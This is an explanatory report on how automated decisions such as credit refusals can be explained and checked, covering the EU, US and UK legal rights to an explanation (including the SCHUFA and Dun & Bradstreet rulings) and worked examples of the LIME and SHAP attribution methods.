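# Explaining AI decisions to regulators, courts and the people affected: can automated recommendations be checked?

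## What counts as explaining an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. For example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's score did not meet its cut-off, or an insurer rejects a claim that a program flagged. The affected person is the one the decision is about. The provider builds the software, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. Sometimes one company is both, but many banks and hospitals buy their systems from a separate provider, which limits what they can explain.

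Regulators want automated decisions to be explainable but have not agreed on what that means. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several definitions. US banking agencies define an explanation as an account of how a system gets from inputs to outputs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks that the people affected be able to understand how the outcome came about. A long statistical report could therefore satisfy a bank's US supervisor but fall short of the OECD definition because borrowers could not understand it.

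Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard, define explanation more narrowly. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, an explanation is a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. A general account of how the system works does not explain a particular decision in this sense.

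### Which systems a person can read

The points scorecard is the oldest kind of system still in use. An applicant gets, say, 40 points for five years at the same address and loses 60 for a missed payment, and the lender accepts everyone above a fixed total. A clerk can redo the sum on paper. A scorecard is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can see from its structure how each input affects the output.

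Boosted trees are harder to explain. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is income above 30,000? was there a missed payment last year?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds or thousands of small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their numbers. Anyone can read one tree, but nobody can keep track of a thousand, because the same input recurs in different combinations. Financial firms also use boosted trees more than any other type of model. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, they made up 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, came second with 10%. Those figures are two years old and include internal uses that don't involve decisions about people.

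A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units joined by links. Training adjusts the numerical weight of each link, and a single weight, such as 0.37, means nothing by itself. A language model is a very large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, and a deployer might use one to summarise a claim file or recommend an outcome. Unlike the other systems, it will write a fluent reason for its recommendation when asked. That reason is another output of the same network, and it may or may not describe the computation that led to the recommendation.

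Boosted trees, neural networks and language models are normally opaque, meaning a person cannot follow the path from input to output by reading them. Whether a model is opaque depends on its size as much as its type. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, count decision trees as readable only while they are small enough for a human to comprehend. A rulebook with several hundred interacting rules is already too large for most people to comprehend.

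In an influential 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people cannot follow a system. One is secrecy, as when a lender treats a readable scorecard as a trade secret. Another is lack of expertise, since publishing the code does little for a borrower or a judge who cannot read it. The third is the scale and complexity of the model, which prevent even the engineers who built it from understanding how it works. A court can overcome secrecy with a disclosure order and lack of expertise with an expert witness, but neither helps much when even the expert cannot follow the model.

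In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) asks to whom a system is opaque. He uses "shallow opacity" for cases where the institution could find out the reasons for a decision but does not pass them on. Often the institution, which must reply to the customer, does not fully understand the system either. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% reported a complete one. The main cause of partial understanding was the use of models bought from third parties.

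### Explanations made afterwards

A deployer with an opaque model can still produce an explanation, called a post-hoc explanation, by running a separate method on the model after the decision. The two most common forms are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output, and counterfactual explanations, which state which change in the inputs would have led to a different decision.

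Explanations also differ in what they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that the model rejected a loan application because the applicant's income was too low. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. Fresz and colleagues give the example of a rule that everyone earning above €100,000 gets a loan. Neither kind can replace the other, because income may hardly matter for most applicants and still be the reason the model rejected one of them.

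The most important property of a post-hoc explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed. This differs from plausibility, which is how well the explanation fits what its reader already believes. If a model marks down people who apply at 3 a.m., "your income is too low" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a refusal. The faithful explanation, "you applied at 3 a.m.", would sound absurd. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that faithfulness can be measured by treating the explanation as a small model of its own, varying the applicant's details slightly, and counting how often it predicts the same result as the real model. Asking readers whether they find an explanation convincing measures only plausibility.

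### One refusal, four audiences

In an invented case, Dana applies for a loan of €12,000. The bank's boosted-tree model puts her chance of default at 9.4%, and the bank refuses everyone above 8%. A feature attribution ranks time with current employer as the largest factor against her, so the bank writes that she has not been in her job long enough. The bank's file records her as having worked there for seven months. She has worked there for six years, but the firm changed its legal name after a merger and a data supplier recorded a new job.

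Dana may want three things from the bank, and each requires a different explanation. If she only wants to understand the decision, the letter is enough. If she wants recourse, meaning steps that would get her a better decision next time, a counterfactual would be better, such as being told that she would have got the loan with two years in the job. But following that advice would mean waiting seventeen months for the database to show time she has already worked. She needs contestability, the practical ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it changed. For that, the bank must show her the entry itself, because she would see at once that "seven months" is wrong but could not spot the mistake from "length of employment".

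The loan officer who acts on the score can see from Dana's payslips that the entry is wrong, but the letter doesn't tell her whether correcting it would bring the estimate below 8%. She needs to know which facts the model had, how heavily the result depends on each, and how far to trust a figure so close to the cut-off. Doctors have similar needs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the argument that an explanation written for software auditors gives clinicians almost no help, and that one simple enough for patients gives them little more.

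Suppose Dana sues, arguing that the employment factor works against women who have taken career breaks. The court needs grounds that the other side can test, which means having the stored inputs, the exact version of the model, and the means to run it again. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest feeding the system the same case with only the protected characteristic changed. If the outcome changes, they argue, the law needs no further detail about how the system works, and the company can keep its trade secrets. Although a changed outcome is strong evidence, an unchanged one is weak evidence because, as they warn, a model that never receives an applicant's sex can reconstruct it from other data, such as shopping patterns. The test also depends on records of decisions, which software doesn't keep unless someone designs it to.

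The regulator has 200,000 applications to consider. It needs to know whether roughly nine in a hundred borrowers with Dana's estimate really default, whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups, and whether the model will hold up in a recession. It can't learn any of this from a faithful letter to Dana. Nor can Dana learn whether the model was wrong about her from a validation report showing that it is sound on average. Under the guidance for insurance supervisors that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, firms should fit the depth of explanation to the audience, giving auditors and supervisors more technical information than policyholders. That is sensible, but it means that a claim that a system is explainable is incomplete unless it specifies the audience.

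### Explained, correct, justified

Dana's case also shows how easily people confuse three questions. The first is how the model produced its output. It estimated 9.4% largely because the file contained the number seven, and the attribution may be entirely faithful on that point. The second is whether the output was correct. It was incorrect, or at least based on false information. Nobody will ever learn whether Dana would have repaid, because she did not get the loan, and the correctness of such estimates can be checked only across many similar borrowers. The third is whether the decision was justified. That depends on whether the bank may refuse people on this ground, whether the ground is relevant, and whether the bank gave her a fair chance to object.

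A faithful explanation, a correct prediction and a justified decision can each occur without the others. A lender might find that postcodes predict default accurately because they track ethnicity. Even if the lender explained the model's output faithfully and the prediction was correct, refusing the loan could still be unlawful. In another case, refusal might be plainly justified because an applicant's debts far exceed anything they could repay, even though no one can trace how the model reached that result.

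Philosophers describe the gap in terms of two kinds of reason. Motivating reasons are those on which a decision-maker acted, while normative reasons count in favour of the decision whether or not anyone acted on them. *Justifiability and AI* uses this distinction to argue that justifiability is a separate goal from explainability. Müller observes that a customer who asks why the bank turned her down wants a justification as well as a cause. Post-hoc methods provide causes at best. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that these methods do not even supply motivating reasons, because an opaque model has no recognisable concerns or beliefs that could make its output seem sensible. Graff also argues that presenting attributions as "the model's reasons" invites people to rely on them too much. In Dana's case, "length of employment" describes what affected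 the model's output, but the bank still has to say why that should count against her.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

A standard objection, made by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, is that all this asks more of software than anyone asks of people. Much human judgement relies on hunches and first impressions. They quote a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed young applicant than to an unshaven one, though a refusal letter would not give that as the reason. People are also often wrong about their own motives. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice,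 and sincerely explained a choice they had not made.

Zerilli and colleagues object to demands to see a system's inner workings, though not to a right to explanation. They think such demands set a standard no human meets, and they seem to be right. The Harvard group agrees, arguing that the law does not require people to trace the signals through their neurons when they explain a decision, so it need not require a trace of every bit in an AI system.

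Institutions want reasons that others can examine, not descriptions of brain processes. In the United States, a judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can challenge it, and an agency that adopts a new policy must explain the change in public. Juries are exempt, partly to shield them from popular pressure. Such norms and outside checks may make up for individuals' poor self-knowledge. Peters adds that giving a reason tends to bind the person who gives it. If a loan officer tells Dana that two years in a job would be enough, she and the officer's colleagues can use that statement to challenge a later refusal. A post-hoc explanation does not change the model. Peters claims only that humans are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and the argument supports little more than that, since people can also break their commitments.

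In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people may be just as opaque as machines but denies that this settles anything. Human opacity is familiar and much the same from one person to the next, whereas models vary with their data and design and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has learned to look for. This argument is stronger against a neural network with thousands of inputs than against a scorecard. Familiarity also has limits, because knowing that loan officers can be prejudiced has never made it easy to prove that a particular officer was.

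An examiner can test software in a way that nobody can test a loan officer, an advantage the comparison tends to leave out. If the bank kept its records, the examiner can run Dana's application through the same model again, changing seven months to six years, and see whether the result changes.

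## What does the law require to be explained, and to whom?

Dana can't rerun the bank's model, so she depends on what the law obliges the bank to tell her. In the European Union, these obligations come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to almost every organisation that handles personal data. For years lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), settled most of that disagreement in two cases about credit scores. Two newer EU laws have added further rights.

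### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For automated decisions, the controller is usually the deployer, but a credit agency that calculates scores for banks is a controller too.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

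Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to tell people that it makes automated decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" along with the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for the same information.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding on their own.

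In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued from this that the GDPR gave nobody a right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text left it in the recital. They also argued that because a controller must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before it decides anything, that information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they read it the same way. On their reading, Dana could learn that the bank scores applicants and roughly what goes into the score, but not why it refused her.

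Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that the articles amounted to a right to explanation, whatever it was called. They thought information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who gets it, and that it should at least help that person use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be separated from explaining a decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same inputs, a full account of the system, together with Dana's data, already explains her result. This argument works for a points scorecard but helps less with a thousand boosted trees, because a full account of the trees would mean nothing to her.

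### When a score counts as the decision

The right to information about automated decisions is of little use if every company involved says another one made the decision. This happened to a German woman known in the proceedings as OQ. A lender turned her down after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

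In December 2023 the CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A narrower reading would have left a gap in protection. Only the bank would have counted as making the decision and owed OQ an explanation, but it generally would not have known how the agency produced the score.

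The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not people invoke it. A score that largely decides who gets credit is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court seriously doubted whether German law provided one, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

The ruling's scope depends on the word "strongly", which the CJEU did not define. The court was working from a finding that low scores almost always led to refusal. A bank whose staff read payslips, talk to applicants and often depart from the score probably falls outside the ruling. Many lenders fall between these two cases.

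### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough.

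The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. Yet the operator had turned her down for lack of creditworthiness. The Vienna court that took up the enforcement case suspected that the agency's information was untrue and appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

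In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The court drew on Recital 71 but placed the right in the binding article, as Selbst and Powles had, and for much the same reason: people who do not understand why a decision went against them cannot properly contest it. Wachter and her colleagues correctly identified one limit that remains. The judgment concerns decisions that fall under Article 22, so someone refused by a human who merely consulted a score may not be able to rely on it.

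The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. A controller has to find a simple way of telling the person what the decision rested on, however complex the system is. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, with Chris Russell, soon after denying that the GDPR required any explanation.

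For Dana, the bank might satisfy this requirement by writing that two years in her job would have got her the loan, but that advice would still rest on the false entry of seven months. The CJEU dealt with such errors separately. The right to check whether the data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their personal data. Dana should therefore ask for a copy of her file as well as the explanation. The file would be more useful to her because it would show the false entry.

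The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to verify that the decision rested on it. The judgment is less helpful on this point. The words "actually applied" plainly mean that the explanation must be faithful, and if the national court confirms that the score Dun & Bradstreet showed CK differed from the one that counted against her, the company has to explain why. But readers can seldom test whether a short, plain explanation is true. CK noticed a problem only because the explanation contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a plausible explanation with a low score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

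Austrian law generally denied people access to information if this would reveal a trade or business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would expose other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores might have done. The authority or court can therefore examine the formula, although the affected person may still have to take the result on trust.

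### Three European rights compared

Dana also has a more specific right under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. A third right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, covers decisions that rely on certain AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems by use, including credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, public benefits, asylum claims and the pricing of life and health insurance.

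| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
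| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; a chance to respond; a review | The system's role in reaching the decision, and the decision's main elements |
| Who must answer | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The creditor | The deployer |

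The biggest practical difference is in what triggers each right. Suppose a loan officer reads Dana's score, looks at her file for a few minutes and refuses the loan. The bank could argue that a human made the decision, so the GDPR right does not apply. It could not make that argument under the directive, which requires only that the assessment involve automated processing. The directive also entitles her to have the bank review both the assessment and the decision, so a person at the bank would have to look at her payslips. The directive would probably not help CK, because a monthly phone subscription is not normally a credit agreement.

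Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes part, and it extends beyond credit. It would help a benefit claimant whose caseworker stopped payments after seeing a risk score, or a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected on a program's advice. They can demand less information about the model than under the GDPR. An explanation of the system's "role" might tell an applicant that it ranked 400 people and the recruiter read only the first thirty. That is useful to know, but it doesn't explain why the applicant came 212th. The "main elements of the decision" should include the human's reasons, which no post-hoc explanation method can supply.

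The list in Annex III has gaps. It covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not the handling of claims, so if an insurer rejects a claim that a program flagged, the policyholder would have to rely on the GDPR. Most diagnostic software comes under separate rules for medical devices. Article 86 excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will often add little for a borrower like Dana.

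All three rights also work only if whoever must explain a decision has the information to do so. The credit directive requires a lender to explain its assessment even if it bought the score from an agency. A lender that only partly understands a model it bought will need a contract that requires the supplier to provide the explanation.

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise the rules were late, and in July an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

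On the Act's wording, Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties of those who build and use them, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the amended Act with every change marked, and there are none in Article 86. The Act's general starting date did not move either, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes in its timeline. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, also gives 2 August 2026 as the start for everything that was not already in force and that the omnibus did not postpone.

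It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Dana could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the omnibus did not postpone.

The bank's better argument is Article 111(2). It exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. For Annex III systems the date is now 2 December 2027, so every system in use today predates it. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86, so the right would formally be in force but apply to no system. A court might well reject that reading, because the recital on this clause refers to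 systems placed on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, and Article 86 began to apply in August 2026. Even then, systems placed on the market before August 2026 would be exempt if their design had not changed significantly. The same recital extends the exemption to later copies of a product with an unchanged design, so a bank that buys an old scoring product in 2028 may also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

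The provider's duty to design a system so that deployers can interpret its output is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until that duty applies, a deployer that owes someone an explanation under Article 86 cannot use the Act to get the necessary information from the provider.

Enforcement has become somewhat easier in the meantime. Anyone can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, and A&O Shearman point out that consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the Act since 27 July 2026. Collective actions suit a right that may be worth too little to any one person to justify a lawsuit.

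The omnibus on AI does not change Article 22 of the GDPR, but a separate European Commission proposal from November 2025, part of a wider package on digital law, would rewrite it. The new text would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make automated refusals easier to justify. The right to information in Article 15 would remain. According to *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the European Parliament was still working on the wider package in June 2026. The present Article 22 stands until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

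### What national courts and authorities have ordered

Most people who want an explanation will write to the company, then perhaps to a data protection authority, and will never reach the EU's Court of Justice. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) examined cases from courts and authorities across the EU and found disputes about the right's scope, its content, and how to balance it against other interests. They expect the AI Act's right to raise the same questions because its text leaves as much undefined.

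The best-known ruling on the scope of the GDPR's rules for automated decisions came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had deactivated taxi drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court regarded that review as little more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain them. On this reasoning, a company cannot avoid the rules by adding a token human review.

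Disputes about the content of an explanation often start with a form letter. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it had automatically rejected an online credit card application. The applicant, who had a good credit score and a high regular income, asked why. The bank sent general remarks about its scoring procedure but would not say what had counted against him, so he could not tell whether it had made a mistake. Dana would be in the same position with a letter that said only "length of employment".

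The two cases that reached the CJEU show how uneven national practice was before it ruled. The Austrian authority sided with CK, while its counterpart in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken the law. CK gained little from winning, because the CJEU's judgment came more than five years later and sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would go through that over a phone contract, so a lender that sends vague letters can expect few challenges.

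### Colorado, California and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. Credit rules have long required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and some states have begun to legislate more broadly.

Colorado passed a wide-ranging AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new act, SB 26-189, covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from 1 January 2027 deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can ask for the personal data the system used, have factual errors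 corrected, and request meaningful human review.

On paper, Dana would do well under this law. She gets the notice without asking, whereas in Europe she has to know that she can make a request. The right to correction addresses her actual problem, and the review gives her a second decision. But the description covers the system's role, as in Article 86, and may not explain much about why the system scored her as it did. The attorney general is due to clarify the notices' content in rules by the day the act takes effect.

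She could not sue the bank for a bad notice, because the act gives individuals no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any problem that seems fixable. The act also exempts certain organisations to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations, an exemption that matters most in heavily regulated sectors such as banking.

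California's privacy agency has issued similar regulations. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must give notice before using the technology and in many cases let people opt out. On request, it must explain the logic in a way that lets the person understand how the system processed their information to produce its output about them. Both this requirement and the scope of the rules are closer to the GDPR than to Colorado's law. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. However, much of the data banks hold falls outside California's privacy statute because federal financial privacy law already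 covers it.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means on any lawful ground except, broadly, where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

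British residents can still ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", because British law uses the same words as Article 15. British courts may take the judgment in CK's case into account, but it does not bind them because it came after the UK had left the EU. Someone in Dana's position in London therefore has a good argument for a full explanation, but is less certain to get one than she would be in Vienna.

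### What the texts leave undefined

These laws differ in how much a machine must contribute to a decision before people gain rights. The GDPR requires a decision based "solely" on automated processing, which SCHUFA extends to scores on which someone else draws strongly. Colorado's law requires material influence, and the credit directive requires only some involvement. None of them sets a numerical threshold, so if loan officers overturn the software's recommendation in 2% of cases, one court might see real human judgement and another a formality. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22, but it is unclear when, if ever, a controller must provide it for other decisions.

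What an explanation must contain is just as unclear. A counterfactual may satisfy the GDPR, but usually many different changes would have got Dana the loan, such as more time in her job, a smaller loan or one fewer credit card. The CJEU did not say which of these the bank has to mention, and a bank could choose the one least embarrassing to itself. The court's two accounts of its ruling also differ slightly. The English text of the judgment says that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the court, adds that they must understand how the controller used those data.

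No legislature has set a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" fits a scorecard, where the bank can state the points. With boosted trees or a neural network, a bank will usually run a feature attribution method and translate the result into a sentence, but two such methods can rank the factors differently for the same applicant. The GDPR does not say which method to use, how closely the explanation must match the model, or who should check. An authority or a court can investigate if a case reaches it. The bank knows its own model best, but has little reason to look for errors in an explanation that the applicant has accepted.

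## How do the main explanation methods work?

Banks choose their own methods, and most choose some kind of feature attribution. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of firms already using AI used some method to explain it. The most common methods were ranking a model's inputs by overall importance (72%) and SHAP (64%), which divides a single output among the inputs.

Later evidence is more limited but consistent with this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 24 had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques between them. Eighteen said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten cited rigorous research. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes SHAP and an older method, LIME, as the two most widely adopted post-hoc methods.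 *XAI-Arena* (2026) adds counterfactual explanations and two global methods to the list. The first global method, the partial dependence plot, shows how a model's output changes as one input varies. The second, permutation importance, measures how much accuracy the model loses when one input's values are shuffled among the cases.

An invented applicant, Ruth, illustrates how the local methods work. Her lender approves everyone who scores at least 55, and she scores 40. To keep the arithmetic short, the lender's model has only two inputs, annual income and credit utilisation (the share of a person's credit limit that they have borrowed). Ruth earns €24,000 a year and has borrowed 90% of her limit. Nobody at the lender can understand the model by reading it, but staff can enter any income and utilisation and get a score.

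### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, estimates which inputs matter most for cases close to the person's own. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* The software creates, say, 5,000 artificial applicants by randomly changing Ruth's figures, and runs the lender's model on each one. Then it fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the resulting scores, counting errors more heavily for applicants whose figures are closer to Ruth's.

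In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, z runs over the artificial cases, π(z) is the weight of each case, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple, for example by limiting the number of inputs it may use.

For Ruth, the result might be that each extra €1,000 of income adds about 1.5 points and each ten-point fall in utilisation adds about 3. These figures hold only for applicants similar to her. Someone who earned €40,000 and used 30% of their limit would score 82 by this rule, but the lender's model gives them 70.

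The user chooses how quickly the weights fall off with distance from Ruth's case. This choice matters with boosted trees because their scores change in steps. If the weights fall off too quickly, every case that counts may get the same score as Ruth, and LIME would report that neither input matters. If they fall off too slowly, the simple model describes people who are nothing like her. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model can be too irregular, even close to the case, for any weighted sum to describe it. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the artificial cases and showing the user the result.

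With text and images, LIME removes words or greys out patches instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This flaw would not have been visible from the accuracy figure alone. But the choice of what to remove or grey out limits what LIME can find. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, greying out patches will not reveal it, because the tone covers the whole picture.

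LIME runs the model many times but needs no access to its internals, so in principle an outside examiner could use it on a lender's system without seeing any code. The running time is roughly the number of artificial cases multiplied by the time the model takes to score each one. In 2016, 5,000 cases took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

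### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME describes how the score changes for inputs close to Ruth's. A lender more often wants to explain a gap, such as why she scored 30 points less than someone it approved. Shapley values divide such a gap among the inputs. They come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide what a group of players has earned together. For Ruth, the players are her two inputs and the total to divide is −30 points.

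The calculation needs a reference case, either real or average, to compare with Ruth's. Suppose the lender picks Tom, who earns €40,000, uses 30% of his credit limit and scores 70. The lender replaces Tom's figures with Ruth's, first separately and then together. The score is 60 with only her income, 65 with only her utilisation and 40 with both.

The size of each step depends on the order. If income changes first, the score falls from 70 to 60, and changing utilisation then lowers it by another 20. If utilisation changes first, the score falls by 5, and changing income then lowers it by another 25. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders, which is −17.5 for income and −12.5 for utilisation. These add up to −30, the whole gap between Ruth's and Tom's scores.

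The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S come from Ruth and the others come from Tom. The second bracket is therefore the change in score when Ruth's value for i replaces Tom's. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both proportions are one half:

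Income: ½ (60 − 70) + ½ (40 − 65) = −17.5

Utilisation: ½ (65 − 70) + ½ (40 − 60) = −12.5

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this idea into SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They showed that LIME and several other methods all explain an output as a sum of numbers, one for each input, and that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The numbers must add up to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. SHAP usually replaces Tom with a background dataset, often a sample of past applicants, and averages the results over it.

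The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it fixes how to divide the gap only after someone has decided what score the model gives when an input is "absent". In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) review a series of published ways to decide this and find that they give very different results, which they argue makes the theorem's uniqueness meaningless. The calculation with Tom uses the version they call Baseline Shapley.

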